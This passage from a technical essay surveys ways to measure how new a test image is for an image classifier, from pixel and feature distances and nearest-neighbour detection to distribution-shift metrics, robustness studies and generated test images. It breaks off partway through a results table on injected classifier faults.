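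If a patch with an average value of 0.5 becomes brighter by 0.1, its pattern doesn't change and SSIM is still 0.98, which is the tolerance people want for photographs. But if an all-black patch becomes brighter by 0.1, SSIM drops to 0.0001 / 0.0101, or about 0.01. Most of an MNIST digit is black, so SSIM would score the slightly brighter digit from the first worked example as almost unrelated to the original.

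SSIM doesn't help with the stripes either. Both patterns have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, but their covariance is −0.25 because one is light wherever the other is dark, so the score is about −1, the lowest possible.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), from 2018, compares features instead of pixels. It runs both images through a network that already classifies photographs, and takes the features at several layers. Each layer has a list of features for each position in the image, which LPIPS scales to length 1. If f is the scaled list at one position and w is a list of weights for that layer,

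LPIPS(x, y) = the sum over layers of [ the average over positions of ‖w ⊙ (f(x) − f(y))‖₂² ],

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. To set the weights, its developers showed people an original patch with two altered versions and asked which version was closer to it. They then adjusted the weights to agree with the answers.

A feature in a later layer depends on a large patch of the image, so shifting the image by one pixel usually changes the feature less than it changes the pixels. But LPIPS still compares the features at each position with those at the same position in the other image. If one photograph shows a dog on the left and another shows the same dog on the right, the LPIPS distance between them can be large.

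### One list of features for the whole image

An encoder is a network that turns a whole image into one list of features. Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *SolidMark*, describe how researchers use encoders to look for copied content. The usual choices are the caption-matching network CLIP; DINO, which learned from pictures without labels; and SSCD, which learned to detect copies. If E(x) is the list of features for image x, the cosine distance between two images is

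1 − E(x)·E(y) / ( ‖E(x)‖₂ ‖E(y)‖₂ ),

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. For lists u and v that already have length 1, the squared l2 distance is

‖u − v‖₂² = 2 − 2(u·v),

or twice the cosine distance. Cosine distance and l2 distance between scaled features therefore always pick the same nearest neighbour.

The encoder's training determines which differences between images affect the distance. CLIP is trained with captions, which rarely mention that a stripe has moved by one pixel, so its training probably does little to make it encode such details. Kriplani and colleagues say that encoders of this kind tolerate small changes such as a shift in perspective, but that DINO does badly at finding pixel-for-pixel copies.

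### Distance to the k-th nearest training feature

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses feature distance to detect images from a different source than the training data. The features come from the classifier's own last layer before the class scores.

1. Run every training image through the network and scale its features to length 1.
2. Do the same for the test image.
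3. Sort the training images by l2 distance from the test image, and keep the distance to the k-th closest.
4. Flag the test image as new if this distance is above a threshold that 95% of familiar images fall below.

When k is 1, this is the nearest-training distance with features in place of pixels, and the threshold serves the same purpose as a held-out baseline. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. With a larger k, one odd training image can't make a strange input look familiar. But a generated copy of that image will also look new, so k = 1 is better for finding copies.

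Scaling the features seems to matter a lot. Sun and colleagues report that plain nearest-neighbour distance works poorly in an ordinary classifier's features, and they credit their own results to scaled features and classes that form compact clusters.

### Surprise relative to other classes

The same feature distance can mean more in one part of the feature space than in another. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, allow for this by dividing it by the distance to another class. Suppose the classifier labels a test image x a cat. Let p be the training image closest to x among those the classifier also labels a cat, and let q be the training image closest to p among those it labels anything else. With h for the features, the distance-based surprise adequacy of x is

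‖h(x) − h(p)‖₂ / ‖h(p) − h(q)‖₂.

The numerator is the distance from x to the nearest cat, p, and the denominator is the distance from p to the nearest training example of another class, q. If x is 2 from p and p is 4 from q, the surprise is 0.5. If p is only 1 from q, the surprise is 2, although x is no farther from the training set.

Kim and colleagues want this effect because they think inputs near the boundary between classes make more valuable tests. But it means the ratio mixes newness with ambiguity. A sloppy digit that could be a 4 or a 9 can score as high as an image that is far from every training image, even if the training set has many sloppy digits. The ratio also uses the classifier's own answers for the training images rather than their recorded labels.

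Kim and colleagues found that simple detectors built on surprise measures could tell adversarial examples from ordinary images, with a best AUROC of 100% on MNIST and 94.5% on CIFAR-10. AUROC is the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random ordinary image, so guessing gives 50%. Kim and colleagues don't recommend simply looking for inputs with the highest scores, because a traffic sign would score high for a classifier of animal photographs but be irrelevant to testing it.

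### When the measures disagree

The choice of measure can decide which images look like copies. Kriplani and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, trained on CIFAR-10. They looked for copies with a corrected l2 distance that Carlini and colleagues had introduced in 2023. Plain l2 distance had flagged too many nearly plain pictures, such as a small bird in a large blue sky, so the correction divides by the distance to other neighbours:

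corrected distance = (l2 distance to the nearest training image) / (α · the average l2 distance to the n nearest training images),

where α is a fixed scaling factor. With α = 1, a picture that is 4 from its nearest training image and 8 from its neighbours on average scores 0.5. A patch of sky that is about 4 from all of them scores 1, so it should no longer look like a copy.

Even after the correction, most of the ten pictures with the lowest distances were blurry and close to a single colour. Kriplani and colleagues judged that these weren't copies, because they reproduced nothing specific to the training images. Ten pictures is a small sample, but Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest the same bias, since blur and low contrast brought ordinary test photographs closer to the training set.

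In *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024) compared a corrected l2 distance with SSCD on a larger scale. They generated 50,000 pictures from each of two models trained on CIFAR-10 and found each picture's closest training image under both distances. Under each distance, they took the 300 closest pictures from iDDPM, a diffusion model, and the 250 closest from StyleGAN2-ADA, a generative adversarial network.

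Together, the two lists contained just under 600 different pictures for the diffusion model and just under 500 for StyleGAN2-ADA. Identical lists would have given 300 and 250, so the two distances agreed on hardly any pictures. Ross and colleagues then looked at every picture and its match, and found exact copies of training images with both distances. But for StyleGAN2-ADA, only the SSCD list included partial copies, which repeat an object or layout but not the whole picture.

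Neither list was reliable alone, and the team says both distances miss many copies. The lists may differ partly because SSCD was used on such small pictures. Kriplani and colleagues advise using SSCD only on datasets that resemble its training data, such as ImageNet.

Pixel distance cannot detect some copying. Ross and colleagues show several pictures from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, that repeat the layout of one training picture but are far from it in pixel distance. They propose replacing distance with a count of the independent ways the model can vary a picture. If it can vary the colours but not the layout, the count is lower than it should be. This worked fairly well in their experiments, but simple pictures also have low counts, so the method has some trouble with plain backgrounds too.

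### Recent tests of nearest-neighbour detection

Detectors have to find new images rather than copies, and the standard test mixes familiar images with images from other collections. The table gives the share of these foreign images that nearest-neighbour detection accepted as familiar when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. A score unrelated to newness would also accept 95% of the foreign images. The newer figures come from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025), which used nearest-neighbour detection as a baseline for its own method.

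| Test by | Training images | Foreign images | Accepted as familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Five other collections | 29% |
| Sun and colleagues, contrastive training | CIFAR-10 | Five other collections | 11% |
| Sun and colleagues, contrastive training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 39% |
| Stoica and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Four other collections | 24% |
| Stoica and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Four other collections | 53% |

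Contrastive training pulls together the features of images from the same class. It helped a great deal with house numbers and textures, but the network still accepted 39% of CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much like CIFAR-10 photographs but show other classes. The CIFAR-100 photographs are closer than house numbers or textures to what a tester means by a new kind of input.

With 100 familiar classes, the method accepted more than half of the foreign images. Stoica and colleagues measure how far an image's features must move before the classifier changes its answer. The best version of their method accepted 26% of foreign images on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. I would expect 100 classes to be harder than ten, so I would want another team to repeat the CIFAR-100 result.

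Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports that nearest-neighbour detection reached an AUROC of 99.1% on random noise, but only 85.0% on house numbers and 84.9% on CIFAR-100 classes unlike those in CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, Sun and colleagues got 95.5% and Stoica and colleagues 92.8%, with the same type of network as Ray. Feature distances depend on the network as well as the image, and Ray's network was less accurate, at 87% against 94% for Sun and colleagues, which may explain the gap.

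Ray also questions whether compact classes help. Adding a training term that tightens each class lowered the average AUROC of his own detector from 94.8% to 93.7%. But the comparison used one run of each version, and repeated runs of the tightened version varied by almost as much. His detector doesn't use nearest neighbours either, so this is weak evidence against Sun and colleagues. (The detector beats nearest-neighbour distance on house numbers partly because he trained it on other house numbers.)

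A test on radar images shows that feature distance can reflect image content poorly. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on simulated radar images of ten kinds of target, adding heavy random noise to each image. They set the threshold to flag about 1% of noisy simulated images. The table gives the range over four networks, with k = 1.

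| Test images | Flagged as new | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real radar, similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real radar, steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of objects, and pure noise | 100% | no correct class exists |

The simulated images without noise were flagged as new more often than the real ones, but they were easier to classify. They were also hardly new, since 806 of the 1,345 were the originals from which the team had made the noisy training images. With one network's features, the test flagged 1,238 of the clean images, which must include at least 699 of those originals.

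Distance was more useful within a single group. Among the real images from similar angles, the four networks correctly classified 76–92% of those that looked familiar and 52–78% of those flagged as new. Rainey and colleagues conclude that the method is a poor guide to whether a classifier can handle a dataset. That seems right for comparisons between groups, but the method may still be useful for choosing images within a group.

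### When the check shares the classifier's blind spots

Testers often use features from the classifier under test because they already have the network. But a classifier learns features that help with its own task, and these may not capture what makes an input new.

If the classifier in the earlier example, which tells castles from palaces by the clouds, has features that record only the clouds, a photograph of a palace under clouds like those in the castle photographs will have nearly the same features as some training photograph of a castle. The classifier will label it a castle and the distance check will mark it as familiar, so the check misses an image that would have revealed the classifier's reliance on clouds. If the features are exactly the same, the distance is zero and the classifier must give both photographs the same answer.

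*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) measures how much information is missing. For each network, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar images from those of foreign ones. They call it an oracle because, unlike real detectors, it is trained on the foreign images. They treat its remaining errors as unavoidable for any detector using those features. This is an approximation because a more complex classifier might separate some features that a linear one can't, though no classifier can separate identical features.

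The paper also finds that distance can fail to identify new images even when the features contain the right information. Distance combines all the features, so the few that mark an image as new can be obscured by variation in the many others. Oracles that used only the most distinguishing features did much better than ordinary feature-based detectors, but a tester can't select those features without knowing in advance what the new images will be like.

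Zhang and colleagues' low-contrast digits, which feature distance could barely tell from ordinary ones, may be a case of this shared weakness.

A classifier's features contain information that its class scores don't. The CIFAR-10 network that Sun and colleagues used has 512 features and ten class scores. Each score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the scores depend on at most ten directions in the feature space. A change along any of the other 502 or more directions affects feature distance but not the scores. Feature distance can therefore detect some new inputs that the classifier's confidence can't. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) measures variation that doesn't affect the scores and finds that it is often larger for classes with few training images.

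This advantage may shrink with training. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes neural collapse, a result by Papyan and colleagues in which the features of each class contract towards a single point. With ten classes, the ten points span only nine dimensions. A network near this state may have little capacity left to record what is unusual about an image.

### An independent encoder

An obvious solution is to measure distance with an encoder separate from the classifier. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) supports this with results from classifiers trained on a single domain, meaning images of one general kind. Features that identify the domain don't help such a classifier tell its classes apart, because every training image has them. One ordinary classifier accepted 38.9% of images from other domains as familiar, even though its training had started from a pretrained network with more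 varied features. A nearest-neighbour check that apparently used a pretrained network without further training accepted only 0.9%.

But the same check accepted 79.7% of images that showed new classes within the familiar domain, not far below the 95% it would accept if its score were uninformative. According to the paper, this may be because features learned without the class labels do not capture the differences between classes. A general encoder may easily tell a holiday photograph from a medical scan, but place a scan of an unfamiliar disease close to scans of a familiar one. Finding the unfamiliar disease is probably more useful to a tester than finding the holiday photograph.

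An independent encoder also misses some differences between images, and the classifier may miss some of the same ones if both networks were trained on similar photographs. The encoder can also respond to differences that don't affect the classifier's output, and shouldn't. Distances from different encoders aren't comparable, so the tester needs a new held-out baseline for each encoder.

Computing both distances makes sense. If an image is unusually far from the training set under the independent encoder but close to it in the classifier's features, the classifier may be treating something new as familiar, and a person should look at that image first. The result is less informative when both distances are small. The street with the green light could easily be close to the training set under both, because the lamp takes up so little of the picture.

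## New images and new distributions

Nearest-training distance, in pixels or in features, is measured for a single image. A distribution shift is a property of a source of images, defined as a difference between the probabilities with which images occur in training and in testing or use. A large distance and a distribution shift can each occur without the other, though people often take a large distance as a sign of a shift.

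### Two cases

The CIFAR-10 test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, but the held-out baseline shows that they are, on average, far from their nearest training photograph. A new image can therefore be far from every training image even when the distribution has not changed.

For the opposite case, imagine a training set of castles and palaces in these proportions:

| | Cloudy sky | Clear sky |
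|---|---|---|
| Castles | 45% | 5% |
| Palaces | 5% | 45% |

A classifier that looks only at the sky, answering "castle" for cloudy skies and "palace" for clear ones, gets 90% of held-out photographs right. Suppose a tester builds new test sets from photographs that closely resemble training photographs. The classifier scores 100% on a set of only cloudy-sky castles, 50% on a set with equal numbers of castles and palaces under each kind of sky, and zero on a set of only cloudy-sky palaces and clear-sky castles. All three sets are shifted because the proportions changed, but every photograph in them is familiar. The tester could even copy the photographs from the training set, which would make every distance to the nearest training example zero.

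A large nearest-training distance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a distribution shift.

Comparing a whole set of distances with the held-out baseline works better. If the two sets differ by more than chance would explain, that is evidence of a shift. But matching distances don't rule out a shift. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* for nearly any score that reduces an image to one number. Unless all the images at a distance of 9 from the training set are identical, we can make some of them more common and others rarer while keeping their total probability fixed. Doing this at every distance gives a different distribution of images with exactly the same distribution of distances.

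The proof shows that such shifts exist, but doesn't establish how often they occur in practice. In experiments with CIFAR-10 classifiers, Jaziri and colleagues found that standard scores separated foreign images from familiar ones well. But the scores of different kinds of foreign image, such as flipped photographs, butterflies and handwritten digits, overlapped heavily, so it was hard to tell from a score what had changed.

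### Kinds of shift

In a covariate shift, the probability p(x) of an image x changes, but the probability p(y | x) that its correct label is y stays the same. The three castle test sets are covariate shifts in this sense. Jaziri and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases in which some test images come from outside the region that the training source covers. Their examples are new backgrounds, new cameras and adversarial perturbations.

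In a label shift, the frequency of the classes changes, but the mix of images within each class stays the same. For example, castles might make up 90% of the test set, while nine in ten castle images still have cloudy skies.

In a new-class shift, the test images include classes that were not in the training set, such as lighthouses when the classifier was trained on castles and palaces. The classifier can't label a lighthouse correctly because "lighthouse" isn't one of its possible answers, so testers check only whether it can flag the image as outside its training classes.

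Jaziri and colleagues, like many who work on detecting foreign images, call this last kind "semantic shift". Other researchers use "semantic" for any change in what an image shows, as opposed to pixel noise, even if the class stays the same. A castle at night is a semantic change only in this second sense. Calling the lighthouse a "new-class shift" avoids the confusion and leaves "semantic distribution shift" free for the wider meaning.

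### What an attacker does to a distribution

A norm-bounded attack on a test set also produces a distribution shift, and there is a distance between distributions that fits it exactly. For two sets of n images, x₁, …, xₙ and z₁, …, zₙ, the infinity-Wasserstein distance is

W∞ is the smallest possible value of the largest distance ‖x − z‖ in any pair, over all ways of pairing each x with a different z.

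For general distributions P and Q, a coupling replaces the pairing. A coupling is a rule for drawing x and z together so that x follows P and z follows Q. W∞(P, Q) is the smallest ε for which some coupling always keeps x and z within ε of each other (strictly, the infimum of such ε).

If an attacker changes each xᵢ into an image xᵢ′ at most ε away, pairing each original with its altered version keeps every pair within ε. W∞ is the minimum, over all pairings, of the largest distance within a pair, so it is at most ε. Conversely, if W∞ between two sets is at most ε, some pairing keeps every pair within ε, and an attacker could turn the first set into the second by changing each image into its partner. Robust accuracy is therefore the classifier's worst accuracy over all sets within W∞ distance ε of the test set, provided that each altered image keeps its original's label.

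*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) uses a similar setup. Its adversary can choose any fixed test distribution in a neighbourhood of the training distribution, and the size of the neighbourhood measures the adversary's power.

Semantic changes usually fall outside the neighbourhood because W∞ depends on the worst pair. A new background changes many pixels by much more than 8/255, and one such image is enough to push W∞ past ε if no image in the other set is close to it. Any change in class proportions, however small, also falls outside. Siedel and colleagues found no two CIFAR-10 images of different classes closer than 0.212 under l-infinity. If we replace one cat in the test set with a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, any pairing of the old set with the new one must match at least one image with an image of another class. W∞ is then at least 0.212, nearly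 seven times the usual radius of 8/255, although only one photograph in 10,000 has changed.

W∞ between a training set and a test set can be large even when both come from the same distribution. Each test image must be matched with a training image, so W∞ is at least the largest distance from any test image to its nearest training image. For CIFAR-10, that distance is more than 9 under l2. W∞ describes an attacker's options well, but it is close to useless for measuring how much one collection of photographs differs from another. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, likewise points to a mismatch between the metrics behind adversarial examples and the shifts that occur naturally.

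There are exceptions. A slight dimming of the light can stay within 8/255, and the strokes that turned one digit into another in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment can stay within the larger MNIST radii.

### New test sets from the old sources

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to collect new test images from the same distribution as the originals. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 pictures from the photo site Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They repeated the original labelling procedures, with two graduate students on the team labelling the CIFAR-10 pictures and paid online workers checking the ImageNet ones.

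Every classifier was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet network's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

The team considered three causes. Chance is too small, since with 10,000 images it accounts for about one point either way. Researchers might also have tuned their networks to the old test images over the years. If so, the newest networks should have gained little on the new images, but the opposite happened. On CIFAR-10 the results followed the line

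new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%,

so each point gained on the old test set came with 1.69 points on the new one. That leaves a difference between the distributions, which Recht and colleagues consider the most likely explanation. (Near-duplicates of training images in the old CIFAR-10 test set may account for a little of the drop there.)

They then built three ImageNet test sets from one pool of Flickr pictures. Each picture had a selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it when asked for pictures of its class. The sets differed only in how the team used this number.

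| How the team chose pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy changes by 14 points depending on the selection rule, even though the images come from the same source, belong to the same classes and are correctly labeled. This is the castle example with real photographs, since the rules change only how often easy and hard pictures appear. But selection frequency can't fully explain the difficulty. The original images averaged 0.71, almost the same as the matched set, yet accuracy on the matched set was nearly 12 points lower. The team doesn't know what makes the new pictures harder. People did about as well on the new CIFAR-10 pictures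 that were hardest for the networks as they did on the old ones.

### Removing the closest training images

If distance to the training set explained performance under a distribution shift, models trained on two sets equally far from every test image should perform similarly. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) ran nearly this experiment in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*

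CLIP classifies a picture by finding which of several captions, such as "a photo of a dog", fits it best. It does far better on drawings of ImageNet objects than classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs do. But its training pictures come from the web, which has plenty of drawings. LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test drawings, compared with 0.04% of them for the ImageNet training set.

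They measured the similarity of two pictures as the cosine between their features in a separate CLIP network. For each test drawing, they found the most similar ImageNet training photograph, then deleted every web picture that was more similar to the drawing than that photograph was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million web pictures. For each drawing, the closest match in the remaining web pictures and the ImageNet training set combined was then exactly as similar as the closest match in ImageNet alone. Finally, they trained CLIP again from scratch.

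| Training pictures | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | Accuracy on drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Web pictures and ImageNet | 68.7% | 50.2% |
| The same, without those too similar to the drawings | 68.3% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet only, at the same ImageNet accuracy (predicted) | 68.3% | about 14% |

Deleting the closest pictures lowered the score by 5.4 points, so they did help. But scores still differed by about 30 points between two training sets whose nearest pictures were equally similar to the test pictures.

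Within a single network, similarity to the training set predicted accuracy well. CLIP classified 35% of the drawings correctly when their closest training picture had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when the training set contained a duplicate. The same pattern appeared in Rainey and colleagues' radar images, where distance was useful for sorting images within a group but misleading for comparing images from different groups.

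Mayilvahanan and colleagues credit the remaining gap to the size and diversity of the web collection. That is plausible, but the ImageNet classifiers behind the 14% also differed in learning from plain labels instead of captions. The deletion removed drawings that closely resembled a test drawing, such as drawings of dogs for a drawn dog, but left other drawings in place, so the experiment doesn't show that CLIP can handle drawings without having seen any. CLIP might have learned what drawings look like from drawings of cats and what dogs look like from photographs. The team leaves that question open and doesn't claim to have measured performance on a truly unfamiliar kind of picture, partly because nobody can say exactly which images count as drawings and whether, for example, tattoos do.

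### Pixel robustness under natural shifts

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for every distribution within W∞ distance ε of the training images. Most natural shifts are larger than that, so any benefit on them would go beyond what the training is designed to provide.

There doesn't seem to be much of a link between robustness to altered images and robustness to new ones. Recht and colleagues used their new images to test an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Madry and colleagues, and it fell almost exactly on the line for ordinary networks. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger study, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, with 204 ImageNet classifiers and 213 test conditions. They call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to make them.

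Their measure allows for the fact that better classifiers do better nearly everywhere. Suppose one classifier drops from 80% to 75% under a shift and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate, but the shift hurt it far more. Taori and colleagues fit a curve β that predicts a standard classifier's accuracy under the shift from its ordinary accuracy, and define

effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − β(ordinary accuracy).

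"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" also defines relative robustness, the accuracy under the shift with some special training minus the accuracy without it. A useful method should raise both effective and relative robustness.

On newly collected datasets, most special training methods, including adversarial training, gave little or no effective robustness. Only larger and more varied training sets helped on several shifts, and they didn't always help. Adversarially trained classifiers did have effective robustness on tests that count the worst answer among neighbouring video frames that look alike to people, averaging 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. But their relative robustness was negative, at −8.5 and −0.7 points for one common architecture. They were steadier from frame to frame than their ordinary accuracy would predict, but that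 accuracy was so much lower that they still made more mistakes than classifiers with standard training.

Adversarial training can also make classifiers less robust to some new distributions. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, ten trained against l2 attacks and ten against l-infinity attacks. With simulated noise and blur, these classifiers lost about the same share of their accuracy as ordinary classifiers did. They lost a larger share than ordinary classifiers on ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects that people took at home from odd angles.

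Moayeri and colleagues blame a greater reliance on backgrounds. An l2 attacker can make only a limited total change to the image. If a classifier uses both a bird and the water behind it, the attacker has to divide that change between them, so training favors using both, even though the water is the worse clue. An l-infinity attacker can change every pixel by ε, however much the other pixels change, so the advantage of using both disappears unless the background clue is strong enough to survive a change of that size.

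Their experiment on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto landscapes, has the same structure as the castle example. In training, 95% of the birds have a matching background (water for waterbirds, land for landbirds), compared with half in the test set. Mismatched backgrounds reduced accuracy more for all ten l2-trained classifiers than for an ordinary one, but this was true of only six of the ten l-infinity-trained classifiers. This matches the theory's prediction, although pasted birds are not quite natural images.

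*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compares 55 ImageNet classifiers and also finds a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within the same architecture. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) examine how well resistance to attack carries over to shifted images. They report an almost perfectly linear trend across 706 networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so a network that resists attacks better on familiar images tends to resist them better on shifted ones. This doesn't imply that the network also handles shifted images better when there is no attack.

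The newest study, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026), complicates the trade-off. It analyses a simplified problem with one reliable clue and one unreliable clue. The unreliable clue agrees with the label with probability ζ in training (0.9 for the clouds in the castle example) and 0.5 in testing. Wang, Pan and Wang fit a linear classifier, use it to perturb the training data, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data.

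The trade-off persists in many cases. But when ζ is moderate, l-infinity perturbations can make the second classifier rely less on the unreliable clue and do better on the balanced test. When ζ is extreme, this happens only if the reliable clue is easy to learn. Wang and colleagues also checked these results with ordinary adversarial training, but only on simulated data. Their analysis may help explain why Moayeri and colleagues' l-infinity results were mixed, though nobody has yet shown this with photographs.

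### Distances between sets of images

To measure a shift directly, testers compare two sets of images as wholes. The Fréchet distance, the basis of the FID score, summarises each set's features by their average m and covariance matrix C, which records how the features vary together:

Fréchet distance = ‖m₁ − m₂‖₂² + trace( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^(1/2) ),

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the feature is 1 for a cloudy sky and 0 for a clear one. Half of the castle and palace photographs are cloudy, so the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. In a test set with only cloudy skies, the average is 1 and the standard deviation 0, and the Fréchet distance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Measured by the same feature, every test photograph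 is at distance zero from some training photograph.

The Fréchet distance can't see any difference that leaves the averages and covariances alone. The kernel distance looks a little further. With a function k that scores how similar two feature lists are, it is

(average k within set 1) + (average k within set 2) − 2 · (average k between the sets),

which is large when images resemble their own set more than the other one. The usual choice for images is k(u, v) = (u·v / D + 1)³, where D is the number of features.

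Two samples from one source will rarely match exactly, so these distances need a baseline too. In a two-sample test, the tester gets one by pooling both sets, splitting the pool at random into two sets of the original sizes, and computing the distance between them, then repeating the split and calculation until there are, say, 999 distances. If only nine of these are at least as large as the real one, chance alone would produce a distance that large about 1% of the time. With enough images, the test will also detect shifts too small to matter, so testers still need to report the size of the distance.

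In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) sort out-of-distribution datasets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the training set. They compute CLIP features for the training set and each of these datasets, then take four measures: the Fréchet distance, the kernel distance, the angle between an image's features and the closest class average, and the match between an image and captions naming the training classes. A clustering algorithm then groups the datasets by their scores.

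Three versions of CLIP ranked the datasets in much the same order on the first three measures, with rank correlations of at least 0.83. The caption measure was unstable, so it is never used alone. A dataset's group depends on the training set. SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, is in the mid group for the CIFAR datasets but in the far group for Tiny ImageNet. For ImageNet, the same procedure finds two groups instead of three.

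The grouping mattered for choosing a detector of foreign images. In convolutional networks, the older of the two network types in the study, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near datasets, and scores based on the geometry of the features caught up on more distant ones.

The distance between two sets of images measures how large a shift is under the chosen features, but not how much harm the shift does. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained robust networks on several kinds of image and tested them on a kind they had not seen. Robustness carried over, but how well it carried over was not closely related to the FID between the training images and the new ones.

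### Shifts of graded strength

Most natural test sets offer only one strength of shift, so a tester can't gradually increase the snow in a photograph until the classifier fails. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative model to apply 14 changes of weather and style at five strengths each.

They start with Stable Diffusion, whose behaviour depends on a large set of internal numbers θ. For each ImageNet class and each shift they train a small adjustment Δ, which moves the model from pictures of, say, a bus towards pictures of a bus in snow. The model then runs with

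θ + s·Δ,

where s is the strength. They switch the adjustment on only in the later steps of generation, after the model has settled the layout, so the bus stays where it was while the snow builds up.

A picture's failure point is the smallest strength s of a change, such as added snow, at which the classifier's answer is wrong. It is much like the smallest successful adversarial perturbation, but measured by s instead of a pixel norm. Unlike a norm, s has no common unit across types of change, so a failure point of 1.5 for snow can't be compared with one of 1.5 for a painting style.

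At high strengths the bus may disappear, and the test would then count the generator's mistake as the classifier's. The team's filter compares each picture with captions and with the unshifted version of the same picture. On pictures that people had labelled, it removed 88% of those that no longer showed the class and 12% of those that still did. A filter that used only captions removed 90% of the first group but 36% of the second. Many of the pictures it wrongly removed were hard ones, and leaving those out makes classifiers look better than they are.

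Using generated pictures also introduces a shift of its own. A standard network classified only 68% of plain Stable Diffusion pictures correctly, even with no snow added (s = 0). Training the generator to imitate ImageNet's pictures of each class raised this to 74% and lowered the FID to ImageNet from 33.8 to 27.1. It therefore makes sense to judge a classifier by how far its accuracy drops from s = 0 rather than by its raw accuracy.

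Dünkel and colleagues compared more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking could change with the kind and strength of the shift. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports the same problem and adds that one classifier's advantage over another may disappear when the shift gets only slightly stronger.

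## Generated tests that are new, valid and find different faults

Dünkel and colleagues chose their changes, such as snow, in advance. A tester can instead let an algorithm search a generative model for any change that makes the classifier fail. Dunn and colleagues did this in their 2021 paper and argued that the resulting tests reveal faults that norm-bounded tests miss.

### Changing the early layers of a generator

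The generator was BigGAN, trained on ImageNet. It turns random numbers and a requested label into a 512 by 512 pixel picture through 18 layers, each passing a list of numbers, called its activations, to the next. Early layers mostly determine which objects appear and where, while later ones determine materials, edges and colours. A small change to the early activations can move a dog across a lawn or turn grass into snow, and the later layers then adjust the details to match.

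Write gᵢ for the i-th layer and oᵢ for the activations it passes on. The altered generator computes

oᵢ = gᵢ(oᵢ₋₁) + pᵢ,

where pᵢ is a list of small additions. With every addition at zero, the generator produces the seed. The team altered only the first six layers and searched for additions that lower

L = (highest confidence in any class except the target) − (confidence in the target) + c.

The tester picks a wrong class as the target. The search stops when L falls below zero, which means the classifier scores the target higher by more than the margin c. The search takes about 0.8 minutes per test.

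The team assumes that the picture still shows the requested class as long as the l2 norm of all the additions to the generator's activations, taken together, is small. Norm-bounded tests rely on the same assumption for changes to pixels.

### Eight injected faults

The team built eight faulty classifiers to find out whether such tests can reveal a known fault. For one of them, they retrained a network on several hundred pictures of castles and palaces, labelling every cloudy scene "castle" and every clear one "palace". They then generated 200 tests for each classifier, 100 starting from each class, and counted the tests in which the relevant feature had visibly changed in the direction expected from the fault.

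| First class and its false clue | Second class and its false clue | Revealed, first to second | Revealed, second to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, snow | Husky, grass | 68% | 36% |
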